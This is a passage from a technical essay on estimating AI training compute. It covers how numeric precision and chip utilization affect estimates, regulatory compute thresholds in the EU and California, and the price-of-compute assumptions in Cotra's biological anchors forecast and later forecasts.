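| FP32 | 15.7 | 6.0 × 10^22 | 5.2 times too low |
| FP16, ordinary units | 31.4 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 2.6 times too low |
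| FP16, tensor cores | 125 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1.5 times too high |

The rule for large company models works best here. The guide also has two adjustments for networks that don't suit tensor cores. Using the ordinary 16-bit speed would have made the estimate worse, but lowering the utilization to 20 percent would have made it almost exactly right.

Papers often don't name the chip. For those cases, the guide gives average peak speeds by year and number format, based on the hardware in 35 publications. For 2018, the averages are 9.4 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 110 trillion in FP16, so the choice of format changes the estimate 12-fold. The FP16 average for both 2019 and 2020 is exactly 420 trillion. That is higher than the peak of a V100 or an A100, but it matches the figure for a TPU v3 board in the AlphaStar calculation. The average probably comes from Google's papers alone, and each of those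 boards holds several chips. Using it for a 2019 paper whose unnamed GPU was a V100 would overestimate the compute 3.4-fold.

When analysts have enough information to use both methods, the results usually agree fairly well. Epoch AI compared them for a few models and found differences of at most a factor of 1.7. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, compared them for 23 models from Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. It suggests reporting the geometric mean of the two estimates, which would typically be within 20 percent of each. But the developers of all 23 models had disclosed a good deal about them, and estimates for models from more secretive developers are probably much less accurate.

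### Estimates for closed models

Most leading AI companies no longer publish a model's size, its training data or its chip-hours, so outsiders have to estimate training compute from news about data centers and remarks by executives. Even if they know that a company trained a model on 25,000 H100s for 90 days, they still have to guess which numeric precision it used and what share of their peak FLOPs the chips achieved.

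| Assumed utilization | Training FLOP with the BF16 peak | Training FLOP with the FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.8 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 40% | 7.7 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| 50% | 9.6 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The highest estimate is 3.3 times the lowest. All the BF16 estimates are below 10^26 FLOP, a common legal threshold, and all the FP8 estimates are above it.

The FP8 column is probably too high, because runs in FP8 usually achieve a smaller share of their peak. At DeepSeek-V3's speed of 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, the hypothetical run would total 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, well within the range in the BF16 column. An analyst who doesn't know the numeric format can avoid much of this problem by estimating the achieved speed directly. A reasonable range for a dense model on an H100 is 300 to 500 trillion FLOP/s.

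The number of chips and the length of the run are often just as uncertain. Epoch AI's assumptions for GPT-4.5 span a 4.6-fold range in chip-hours. If the format could be BF16 or FP8 and utilization could be 30 to 50 percent, the training compute estimate runs from 9 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP, a 15-fold range.

Compute estimates that start from a price vary by a similar amount. If a company says only that a model cost tens of millions of dollars to train, one analyst might assume $40 million, a rental price of $4 per H100-hour, BF16 and 30 percent utilization, and get 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Another might assume $80 million, $2 per H100-hour, FP8 and 50 percent utilization, and get 1.4 × 10^26. Budget, rental price and number format each contribute a factor of 2 to this 13-fold gap, and utilization contributes a factor of 1.7.

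Anthropic provided a rare check on such estimates in December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 scaling-laws paper, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and that public estimates had typically been too high (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). At the earlier H100 rate of 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million. Anthropic clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to a LessWrong post about the announcement (backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*). In a reply, the user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more than 10^26 FLOP, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

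There is no evidence that the overestimates came from analysts assuming FP8 or too high a utilization. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), reported further remarks by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who didn't mention either. McCandlish said that many recent gains had come from better algorithms and that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. Anyone who inferred the compute from the models' capabilities would therefore have guessed too high. The overestimates could also have come from wrong guesses about the number of chips, the length of the runs or the size of the models.

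### How regulators count operations

These estimates have legal consequences, because some laws apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), an earlier paper with the same main title as the study by Erben and colleagues, gives several reasons for using such thresholds. Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and outside parties such as cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. More compute also costs more, so the rules fall mainly on well-funded companies.

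Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows developers to estimate this total with either the operation count or the hardware formula, as long as they think the error is no more than 30 percent of the figure they report.

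With either method, the European Commission (2025) wants developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues recommended the same rule, because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in 16-bit and 32-bit formats. The rule is harder to defend for FP4, because Nvidia's experiments suggest that an FP4 operation may be worth only 60 to 90 percent of a BF16 one. The rule also weakens the link between compute and cost. If FP8 makes an H100 40 percent faster, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $100 million instead of $140 million but has the same legal status.

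The number format still matters when all operations are counted equally, because the hardware formula uses the chip's peak speed, which depends on the format. The Commission asks for the chip's "peak theoretical performance" without specifying a format. Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the training run's format. If two jobs in different formats share a chip, they recommend the peak for the narrower format, even though this may overestimate the total. For BF16 training alongside FP8 inference on an H100, the overestimate could be as much as twofold.

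One of Erben and colleagues' examples does not count all operations equally. They suggest that the usual 6 FLOP per parameter per token could fall as low as 0.16 for BitNet, a design that uses 1-bit weights and replaces multiplications with additions. They get this by dividing 6 by 38.3, the factor by which BitNet reduces the energy per operation. But removing the multiplications would at most halve the number of operations, so the rest of the reduction comes from weighting each operation by its energy. A BitNet run of 10^26 operations would count as 2.7 × 10^24 under this method, which is below the EU threshold.

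### Utilization in the EU rules

The Commission lets developers leave out operations that a chip repeats to save memory. The utilization in the hardware formula should therefore be MFU, although the term in the annex is only average "GPU utilisation". A developer who used HFU instead, and whose chips repeated every forward pass, would report a third too much. This error is within the permitted margin because it is 25 percent of the reported figure. But a developer who used the "GPU utilization" from a monitoring tool could report more than twice the real compute.

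Using MFU has its own problem, because developers calculate MFU from an operation count. Multiplying it by the number of chips, the time and the peak speed cancels the peak and gives back the same count:

chips × seconds × peak × (tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token ÷ peak) = tokens × FLOP per token

This makes the result independent of the number format, as long as the developer uses the same peak throughout. But it also means the hardware formula can't be used to detect a mistake in the operation count. Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates so that regulators can compare them, which only works if utilization is measured independently, such as with the chip's own counters. Counters like these revealed the miscounted jobs at Nvidia.

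The Commission's examples assume 50 percent utilization, which is higher than most large training runs achieve. One example is a language model with a billion parameters that trained for 370,000 H100-hours. The Commission multiplies that time by 989 trillion FLOP/s and 50 percent to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6-FLOP rule, that much compute would require about 108 trillion tokens of training data, three times as many as any other model in the annex. Even if the model had trained on 36 trillion tokens, the highest figure among the others, its utilization would have been only 16 percent. The Commission's estimate is therefore probably at least three times too high, and it could have found the error by comparing the two methods.

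The annex also has a mistake in its guidance on long texts. It recommends the 6-FLOP rule for "large" models, which it defines as those with many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. The scaling-laws paper it cites uses the model's width in this comparison, not its number of parameters. The Commission's version excludes practically no models, since a billion-parameter model would count as large for any context well below 12 billion tokens. Yet in the earlier example with a context of 100,000 tokens, attention added 83 percent, far more than the 30 percent margin allows. The mistake rarely matters, because developers do most training on shorter texts. For Llama 3.1, Erben and colleagues report that the simple rule gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25.

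### What goes into the total

Besides the main training run, the Commission's total includes the operations a developer uses to generate private training data with another model, even if it discards some of that data. The total excludes failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model that the developer later distills into a smaller one. Erben and colleagues recommended leaving out the operations for synthetic data that a developer could reuse for other models.

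Total training compute includes reinforcement learning, and uncertainty about its utilization can make it unclear whether a model is above the EU threshold. For Reflection AI's Beam, the earlier guess of 18 percent gives a total of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, while the guess of 5 percent gives about 6.5 × 10^24, which is below it. Reflection AI can count the tokens its model generated, but an outsider who has only the chip-hours can't tell whether Beam is above the threshold.

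Adding the stages together also assumes that an operation is equally valuable in each. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that operations used to train a model to reason improve it far more than additional pretraining does. It estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. The reasoning training would therefore have barely changed the total, despite its large effect on what the model could do.

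California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because integer operations count, a developer can't get under the threshold by switching to a format like INT8. The definition gives no rules for precision or utilization, so developers have to decide how to apply the hardware formula.

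Anthropic supported the 10^26 threshold in SB 53 as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has argued for lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish said publicly in December that the 10^26 threshold could miss some highly capable models, IT之家 reported. This tenfold reduction is larger than the usual uncertainty about number format and utilization. All six estimates for the hypothetical run on 25,000 H100s, from 5.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, are well above 10^25.

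## The price of compute in the biological anchors forecast

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, compares the number of operations it would take to train a transformative AI model with the number somebody could buy in a given year:

affordable training FLOP = FLOP per dollar × largest budget for one training run

For 2025 she assumed 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar and a budget of $1 billion, which buys 4 × 10^26 FLOP.

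Cotra spent little time on the price of compute. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar quotes her as saying that the hardware forecasts were the most likely of her estimates to be "knowably mistaken", because she had not read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts or interviewed any hardware experts. In 2022 Cotra raised her starting figure nearly tenfold.

### A V100 at a dollar an hour

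Cotra's starting point was a V100 that rents for about $1 an hour and achieves about a third of its peak speed. With the tensor-core peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, that gives:

125 trillion × 1/3 × 3,600 ÷ $1 = 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar

Cotra used 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020. Doubling that every two and a half years gives the 4 × 10^17 in her spreadsheet for 2025.

The figure only makes sense for 16-bit arithmetic on tensor cores. At the same rent, a V100 running constantly at its FP32 peak would deliver just 5.7 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. Cotra also expected a future gain from switching to 8-bit arithmetic "rather than 16-bit", so her baseline must have been 16-bit.

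Cotra later described one-third utilization as in line with what people were achieving at the time, but GPT-3, the largest language model of the day, achieved only about 20 percent in training. Rounding 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar down to 10^17 removed most of the overestimate. At $1 an hour, the rounded figure requires 27.8 trillion FLOP/s, which is 22 percent of the V100's tensor-core peak. GPT-3's measured speed gives 8.9 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar at the same hourly price, so the rounded figure was 12 percent too high.

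Her estimate for AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II system, is consistent with this. She put its training at about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, and *Transformative AI and Compute* reports her cost estimate as roughly $1 million, which works out to about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar.

### The gains she expected

Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep doubling every two and a half years and then level off as it approached 10^24. In an appendix, she listed improvements that could make computation cheaper over roughly 20 years. The table combines Heim's summary of that list with the passages Hadshar quotes.

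| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic | 2 |
| Cheaper communication | 3 |
| Chipmakers spreading research costs over longer product generations | 2 |
| Buyers using each chip for longer | 2 |
| Economies of scale and further specialization | 2 |
| All together | 144 |

A 144-fold gain over 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate she used, which would give a 256-fold gain. Precision and communication account for a factor of 6, a one-time gain she expected within 5 to 10 years from designing chips for deep learning. Without that factor, the other gains on the list multiply to 24-fold, or a doubling every 4.4 years. Her rate therefore depends heavily on gains that would largely be absent from a price series based on FP32 speeds.

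The twofold gain in peak speed from 8-bit arithmetic arrived early, with the H100 in 2022, but the gain in achieved speed is less clear. DeepSeek-V3's training run, mostly in FP8, achieved 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, less than the 376 to 425 trillion that Llama 3.1 achieved in BF16 on chips with the same peaks. The two models have very different designs, so this doesn't show that FP8 is useless, but an analyst who doubled FLOP per dollar in 2024 because chips supported FP8 would have overestimated what DeepSeek's run achieved.

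Cotra estimated that communication, meaning the movement of data to and from the arithmetic units, accounted for 70 to 80 percent of the cost of a GPU. She thought chips with more localized memory could bring this "more in-line with arithmetic costs", and so make computation about three times cheaper. That factor seems too high for her reasoning. If communication is 75 percent of the cost and falls to equal the other 25 percent, the total falls by half. If it starts at 80 percent, the total falls by a factor of 2.5. A threefold reduction would require communication to become considerably cheaper than arithmetic.

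Lower utilization can also cancel part of this gain. Giving more of a chip to arithmetic and less to moving data raises its peak speed, but the arithmetic units then wait for data more often. A forecast that raises the peak threefold for this reason and keeps utilization at one-third assumes that software or better memory designs will make up for the extra waiting.

If new chips improve more slowly, old ones take longer to become obsolete, and their owners can spread the purchase price over more operations. Using a V100 for four years instead of two cuts its hourly cost, including server, network and electricity, from $1.12 to $0.58, which is almost exactly Cotra's factor of 2 for longer use. A series in FLOP/s per dollar wouldn't show this saving, because neither the chip's speed nor its price changes.

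### Was two and a half years too fast?

In *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2022), Matthew Barnett objected to Cotra's forecast that compute prices would halve every two and a half years for about 50 years. A study by the Median Group, a research organization, had found a halving time of about 3.5 years over the previous decade. Barnett expected prices to keep halving every three to four years, or more slowly as chips approached physical limits. He gave about a 20 percent chance that the trend would robustly speed up within 20 years and then hold the faster pace for another 30.

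Cotra knew that the recent trend was slower, and put the doubling time for 2008 to 2018 at three to four years. She agreed that recent data was probably more informative than old data. But faster growth had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she didn't want to extrapolate from ten slow years to a period several times as long. In addition, a technical advisor thought the A100's improvement on the V100 fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than 3.5.

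Barnett found the argument from older history weak and the one about the A100 particularly weak. Two chips are weak evidence for a 50-year trend, and the growth rate between them depends on the number format. From the V100 in 2017 to the A100 in 2020, peak 16-bit tensor-core speed grew 2.5-fold, a doubling every 2.3 years, but peak FP32 speed grew only 1.24-fold, a doubling every 9.6 years. The advisor's argument works only for 16-bit arithmetic, though that is the right format for training.

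Barnett supported his case partly with slowing growth in single-threaded CPU performance and in the performance of the Top500 supercomputers. The Top500 ranking measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI developers don't use to train large models, and a CPU running a single thread is even less like the hardware they buy.

A commenter on Barnett's post asked a related question, whether chips specialized for AI, better networking and narrower number formats could make the computation used for large training runs get cheaper faster than computation in general, whose price might halve every 3.5 years. The commenter thought this advantage might last ten years, since specialization can't speed up the trend permanently.

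We can test the reply by adding Cotra's one-time sixfold gain to Barnett's trend, assuming that the trend doesn't already include it.

| Years from the start | Doubling every 2.5 years | Doubling every 3.5 years, plus a sixfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16-fold | 43-fold |
| 23 | 590-fold | 570-fold |
| 50 | 1,000,000-fold | 120,000-fold |

The slower trend stays ahead for nearly 23 years with the full sixfold gain in the first decade, but for only about nine years if the only gain is the twofold one from 8-bit arithmetic. Barnett's objection is therefore strongest for the second half of the century, where Cotra also trusted her price forecast least. She considered it solid only until about 2040.

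Later data favor Cotra's rate so far. Epoch AI's doubling time of 2.46 years, based partly on the Median Group's data, is almost the same as hers, although it is for FP32. For 16-bit training, a tenfold gain every 7 or 8 years seems most reasonable, which is a doubling every 2.1 to 2.4 years. Her rate also falls between the two half-precision trends from AI Impacts. These comparisons don't help much in forecasting the years after 2040, because the recent growth includes some of the one-time gains.

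Barnett mainly objected that Cotra used single numbers for the price, the budget and algorithmic progress, so the final distribution left out her uncertainty about them. He wanted a wider distribution, centered on a later date. The reader who defended faster progress replied that a wider distribution also puts more probability on early dates, including those before 2030. This is true as long as the center stays in place, so the remaining disagreement is about the halving time.

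### The 2022 revision

In August 2022 Cotra concluded that her figure for 2020 had been too low, for three reasons that Hadshar quotes. The V100 was already being phased out in 2020, and the A100, released late that year, was 2 to 3 times as powerful per dollar. Large companies paid 2 to 3 times less than the rental price she had used. Utilization seemed to have improved from about a third to "maybe" 50 percent. She used the middle of the range for each of the first two factors.

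| Change | Factor | FLOP per dollar in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | – | 1.0 × 10^17 |
| A100 instead of V100 | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10^17 |
| Prices for large buyers | 2.5 | 6.3 × 10^17 |
| Utilization of one-half instead of one-third | 1.5 | 9.4 × 10^17 |

The factors multiply to about 9.4. Two doublings then raise the result to 3.8 × 10^18 for 2025, the revised figure Hadshar reports. The low ends of Cotra's ranges would give 2.4 × 10^18 for 2025, and the high ends 5.4 × 10^18. She kept the doubling time at two and a half years, apart from separate changes to account for rising investment in research.

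Only the first factor comes from new hardware, and the original trend roughly included it. Cotra mistakenly dated the V100 to 2020 instead of 2017, and three years of progress at her own rate bring a 2.3-fold gain. The A100's 16-bit peak is 2.5 times the V100's, so it delivers 2.5 times as much compute per dollar only if the two rent for about the same price. If an A100 cost 50 percent more per hour, the gain would be 1.7-fold.

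The discount for large buyers corrects the accounting and doesn't reflect any change in chips or their prices. It alone would have raised the 2025 figure from 4 × 10^17 to 10^18. The discount may be too large, because Cotra's original price of $1 an hour may already have included one. Lambda's lowest three-year rate for a V100 was $1.50 an hour in 2020, while dividing $1 by 2.5 gives 40 cents.

The largest companies could cut the cost of a V100 to about 41 cents an hour by paying half the list price for the card, server and network and using them for three years. But that figure already includes some of the gain Cotra expected from longer chip lifetimes, so a forecast shouldn't count that gain again in full.

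The change in utilization is harder to classify. Cotra described it as an improvement since she wrote the report, so it is progress after 2020 rather than a correction to the 2020 figure. Fifty percent is also higher than PaLM's MFU, which is one of the best cases.

However, the optimistic utilization caused little error, again because of the rounding in 2020. The original 10^17 corresponded to 22 percent of the V100's peak, and raising that by half gives 33 percent. The revised figure implies the same utilization. An A100 that costs 40 cents an hour has to achieve 104 trillion FLOP/s to deliver 9.4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, which is 33 percent of its 16-bit peak and within the range that Megatron-LM reached on A100s.

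Both the old and the new figures assume 16-bit tensor cores, so none of the three changes concerned the number format. If Cotra had started from the V100's FP32 peak, her original estimate would have been eight times lower, an error nearly as large as the whole revision.

### Checking the 2025 figures against real chips

An H100 rented at $2 an hour and running at 40 percent of its BF16 peak delivers 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. That is 1.8 times Cotra's original figure for 2025 but less than a fifth of her revised one. Applying her 2.5-fold discount to the rent would raise it to 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, still less than half of her revised figure.

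In Hu's BF16 test, a Blackwell chip did 846 trillion useful operations per second, counted by the 6-FLOP rule. To match 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, it would have to cost 80 cents an hour, which seems too low for the leading chip of 2025, even for a large buyer. A figure between 1 × 10^18 and 2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar looks more realistic, so the original estimate was probably too low and the revised one too high.

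Hadshar found instead in 2023 that Cotra's revised figure for 2025 was already too low. The comparison used Epoch AI's estimate for the GPU with the best price-performance, about 4.2 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. But Epoch AI's data use theoretical peak speeds and the price of the card, whereas Cotra's figure accounts for utilization and starts from a rental price. At one-third utilization, 4.2 × 10^18 becomes 1.4 × 10^18, before adding the cost of a server or electricity. When both figures count only useful operations, Cotra's revised forecast looks too high.

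### Precision in the brain estimates

The other side of Cotra's comparison is the number of operations that training would take, and that estimate starts from the human brain. Joe Carlsmith estimated the brain's computing power in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). His median for one type of brain model was around 10^15 FLOP/s, though he doesn't treat this as the single figure equivalent to the brain. In a summary for Open Philanthropy, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software, and gave less than a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed.

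These estimates don't specify a number format. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses Carlsmith's estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and that each handles a signal roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second. That makes 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals a second. Counting one FLOP per signal converts this to FLOP/s, but doesn't determine whether each operation needs 32 bits or 4.

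For comparison, Carlsmith notes that a V100 costs about $10,000 and performs "up to" about 10^14 FLOP/s. Only the tensor cores are that fast, so this is a 16-bit peak. Using a different precision, or achieved instead of peak performance, changes how many V100s it takes to reach 10^15 FLOP/s.

| Speed assumed for a V100 | Trillion FLOP/s | V100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor-core peak | 125 | 8 |
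| Carlsmith's round figure | 100 | 10 |
| One-third of tensor-core peak | 41.7 | 24 |
| Measured in GPT-3's training | 24.6 | 41 |
| FP32 peak | 15.7 | 64 |

Carlsmith's other example is Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion. He puts its speed at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to its measured speed in 64-bit arithmetic on the Linpack benchmark. By these figures, a dollar spent on V100s buys 25 times as much speed as a dollar spent on Fugaku. But this compares the V100's peak 16-bit speed with Fugaku's measured 64-bit speed, so the ratio is a poor guide to which machine is the better buy.

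An eightfold difference in speed between formats is small compared with the uncertainty about how much compute the brain needs. Suppose that uncertainty follows a bell curve in orders of magnitude, centered on 10^15 FLOP/s, with a 10 percent chance that the brain needs more than 10^21. A computer that does 10^15 FLOP/s then has a 50 percent chance of being fast enough. If that speed is for FP32 and 16-bit arithmetic turns out to be sufficient, the computer is effectively eight times faster, and the chance rises to 58 percent. Going from FP32 to FP4 on Nvidia's Rubin chips increases speed by a factor of about 270, which would raise the chance to 70 percent. Carlsmith's real distribution is probably narrower, which would make the effect larger. With half the spread, the eightfold difference raises the chance to 65 percent.

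Cotra's own adjustments are of similar size. She assumes a transformative model would need about 10^16 FLOP for each second of its experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain, because human-designed software is probably less efficient than what evolution produced. That factor of ten is a judgment, and it could easily be wrong by more than the difference between FP32 and 16-bit.

The missing numeric format matters less for training than for the brain, because three of Cotra's six hypotheses assume scaled-up ordinary neural networks. The model's size is based on the brain, but the training data it needs is estimated from experiments with real networks. Such a model would presumably be trained in whatever format developers use at the time, so it is reasonable to price its operations at 16-bit rates. Experiments in which FP8 barely changed the loss suggest that 8-bit rates would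 be reasonable too. A price at FP4 rates would need a small allowance for lower quality.

Memory is a bigger problem for comparisons between chips and brains. Cotra's central estimate gives the model about 3 × 10^14 parameters, which take up 6 × 10^14 bytes in a 16-bit format. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 7,500 of them to hold the parameters. Ten H100s seem fast enough to run the model at human speed, since their combined BF16 peak is about 10^16 FLOP/s. Running a single copy on all 7,500 would therefore use about 0.13 percent of their peak. In a 4-bit format about 1,900 would be enough, so precision matters here mainly because narrower numbers take up less space.

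### Where a tenfold price error matters

For Cotra's neural network hypotheses, the median training requirement ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending mostly on the "effective horizon", which is how much experience the model needs before it can tell whether its actions worked. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, the full distribution, which includes her other hypotheses, gives non-negligible probability to everything from 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP. The next table shows the cost of three requirements at both of her figures for 2025, with no allowance for better algorithms.

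| Training FLOP | At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar | At 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $2.5 million | $260,000 |
| 10^31 | $25 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 10^38 | $2.5 × 10^20 | $2.6 × 10^19 |

The revision doesn't change which of these runs somebody could afford in 2025. The first is cheap at either price, the second costs trillions of dollars, and the third costs far more than the world's yearly output. The revision changes whether a budget of $1 billion is enough only if training takes between 4 × 10^26 and 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP, about one order of magnitude out of 26. This range moves up every year as budgets grow and prices fall, and the revision matters most when the range includes the values Cotra considers most likely.

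## How later forecasts handled the choice, and what it is worth in years

Every forecast built on Cotra's method needs a figure for FLOP per dollar. Some later forecasters based theirs on retail prices and some on real training runs, and not all of them said which number format they meant. At recent growth rates, most of these differences move a forecast by a year or less.

### The tournament's hardware question

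From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast long-term risks to humanity. Eighty of them were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. Question 47 asked for the lowest price, in 2021 dollars, of 1 GFLOPS "with a widely-used processor" by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050.

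Hadshar converted the superforecasters' median for 2024 to 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Cotra's revised figure for 2025, 3.8 × 10^18, is 5.4 times as high. Hadshar attributes most of the gap to Cotra's discount for large buyers, because the superforecasters were asked for a chip's retail price at release. Together, the 2.5-fold discount and one more year of progress at Cotra's rate would explain a factor of 3.3.

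The tournament's question, as Hadshar quotes it, mentions neither utilization nor a number format, so the answers probably describe peak speeds. If a training run achieves a third of the peak, the tournament's figure falls to 2.3 × 10^17 useful FLOP per dollar, and the gap between it and Cotra's figure grows to 16-fold.

Some forecasters also started from old prices. According to one team's summary, five of its eight forecasters used faulty data, and many relied on an outdated Wikipedia article linked in the question. They predicted higher prices than buyers were already paying. Over three years of nonstop use, 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar is equivalent to 13.5 cents per GFLOPS, more than four times the minimum that AI Impacts had found in 2017. Yet 7 × 10^17 FLOP is also almost exactly what a dollar buys on an H100 at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization. The effects of using outdated prices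 and leaving out utilization seem to have roughly canceled out.

The forecasters also expected slower progress. Their medians for 2024 and 2050 imply that prices halve every 4.1 years, compared with 2.5 years in Cotra's model. Hadshar attributes the short-run difference to gains specific to machine learning, such as narrower number formats, which Cotra counted and the question left out. Over 26 years, the tournament's rate gives an 81-fold improvement and Cotra's gives 1,350-fold. Multiplying the tournament's figure by Cotra's one-time sixfold gain from specialized chips raises it to about 490-fold, equivalent to prices halving every 2.9 years. More than half of the disagreement, measured in halvings, could therefore come from what the question counted.

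With the tournament's median forecasts as inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for transformative AI, 40 years later than her original forecast. The starting price can't explain the delay, because the tournament's figure of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar makes compute cheaper than the 4 × 10^17 she originally used for 2025. Hadshar attributes most of the difference to a slower fall in prices and slower growth in spending, which the tournament's forecasters expected to double every 8.4 years instead of every 2.5.

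### How other models set the factors

*Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines*, a shorter version of Cotra's analysis, starts from her original 10^17 FLOP per dollar for 2020. It rejects a newer Epoch AI estimate of 10^18 for 2023 because that estimate leaves out utilization. This was a good reason, because adjusting for utilization and for the three years between the estimates reduces the gap from a factor of 10 to 1.4. Growth at the model's rate of 1.32-fold a year raises 10^17 to 2.3 × 10^17 by 2023, and one-third utilization lowers 10^18 to 3.3 × 10^17.

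Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model multiplies a GPU's speed by its lifetime and divides by its price. Epoch set the price at $5,000 so that the result for 2023 would be 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, in line with what large training runs achieved. Over a three-year lifetime, which the model assumes if chips improve by 30 percent a year, that result requires a speed of only 21 trillion FLOP/s. Chips that train large models run much faster than that, but they also cost much more than $5,000. The artificial price makes up for everything the calculation leaves out, including utilization and the cost of the server.

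*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the forecast behind the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, states its assumptions more openly. It measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents, based on total processing performance, the bit-weighted measure from US export controls. Its charts assume 40 percent MFU, but its table of how a leading company uses its chips assumes 30 percent. A note gives separate figures of 35 percent for pretraining and 20 percent for post-training, which is largely reinforcement learning.

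Dean assigns 60 percent of training compute to pretraining in 2024, so the weighted average of those two percentages is 29 percent, which supports the 30 percent figure for that year. By late 2027, Dean expects pretraining to take only 5 percent, which lowers the average to 21 percent. The table still uses 30 percent for that date, so it overstates training compute by a factor of about 1.4. Dean expects the leading company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, so the error equals less than four months of growth.

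The number format matters more. Dean counts in 16-bit operations and restates a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP as 4 × 10^28 in FP8, counting each FP8 operation as half of a 16-bit one. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to reach 6,000 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, as much as six H100s. Nvidia's specifications list 4,000 trillion in 16-bit formats and 17,500 trillion in FP8. A Rubin chip therefore equals about four H100s in 16-bit speed, but nearly nine by total processing performance, the measure Dean uses to define a unit of compute.

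The next table converts the four starting figures to a common date, assuming FLOP per dollar doubles every two and a half years. The AI 2027 figure is Dean's compute budget for a leading company in 2025, 10^28 FLOP, divided by the company's spending of $12.5 billion.

| Forecast | FLOP per dollar | Year | Utilization | Adjusted to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament median, from Hadshar | 7 × 10^17 | 2024 | Not mentioned | 9 × 10^17 |
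| *Simplified bio-anchors for upper bounds on AI timelines* | 1 × 10^17 | 2020 | Included | 4 × 10^17 |
| Direct Approach, from Epoch AI | 4 × 10^17 | 2023 | Included through the GPU price | 7 × 10^17 |
| AI 2027, from Dean | 8 × 10^17 | 2025 | 30% | 8 × 10^17 |

The highest of the four is only 2.3 times the lowest. All are below the 1 to 2 × 10^18 that seems realistic for a large buyer in 2025.

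### Turning a factor into a delay

Suppose the largest budget buys C operations today, and this amount doubles g times a year. After t years it buys C × 2^(g × t), so it reaches a requirement of R operations when t = log2(R ÷ C) ÷ g. If C was wrong by some factor, the date moves by:

years = log2(factor) ÷ total doublings per year

The requirement R does not affect the size of the shift, so a threefold error in the price moves the date by the same number of years whether training takes 10^31 or 10^38 FLOP.

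Doublings from different trends add up. If prices halve every 2.5 years, they contribute 0.4 doublings a year. Cotra estimated that spending would double about every two years between 2025 and 2040, which contributes 0.5. Algorithms that halve the training requirement every 2.5 years, within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5, contribute another 0.4. The total is 1.3 doublings a year. (The spending input that Hadshar lists for the model, a doubling every 2.5 years, would make it 1.2.)

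The last column below uses the growth rate of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) that Astral Codex Ten reports for recent years, which is 10.7-fold, or 3.4 doublings, a year.

| Error in FLOP per dollar | Factor | Price trend only | With spending and algorithms | Recent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 peak instead of BF16 | 2 | 2.5 years | 0.8 years | 0.3 years |
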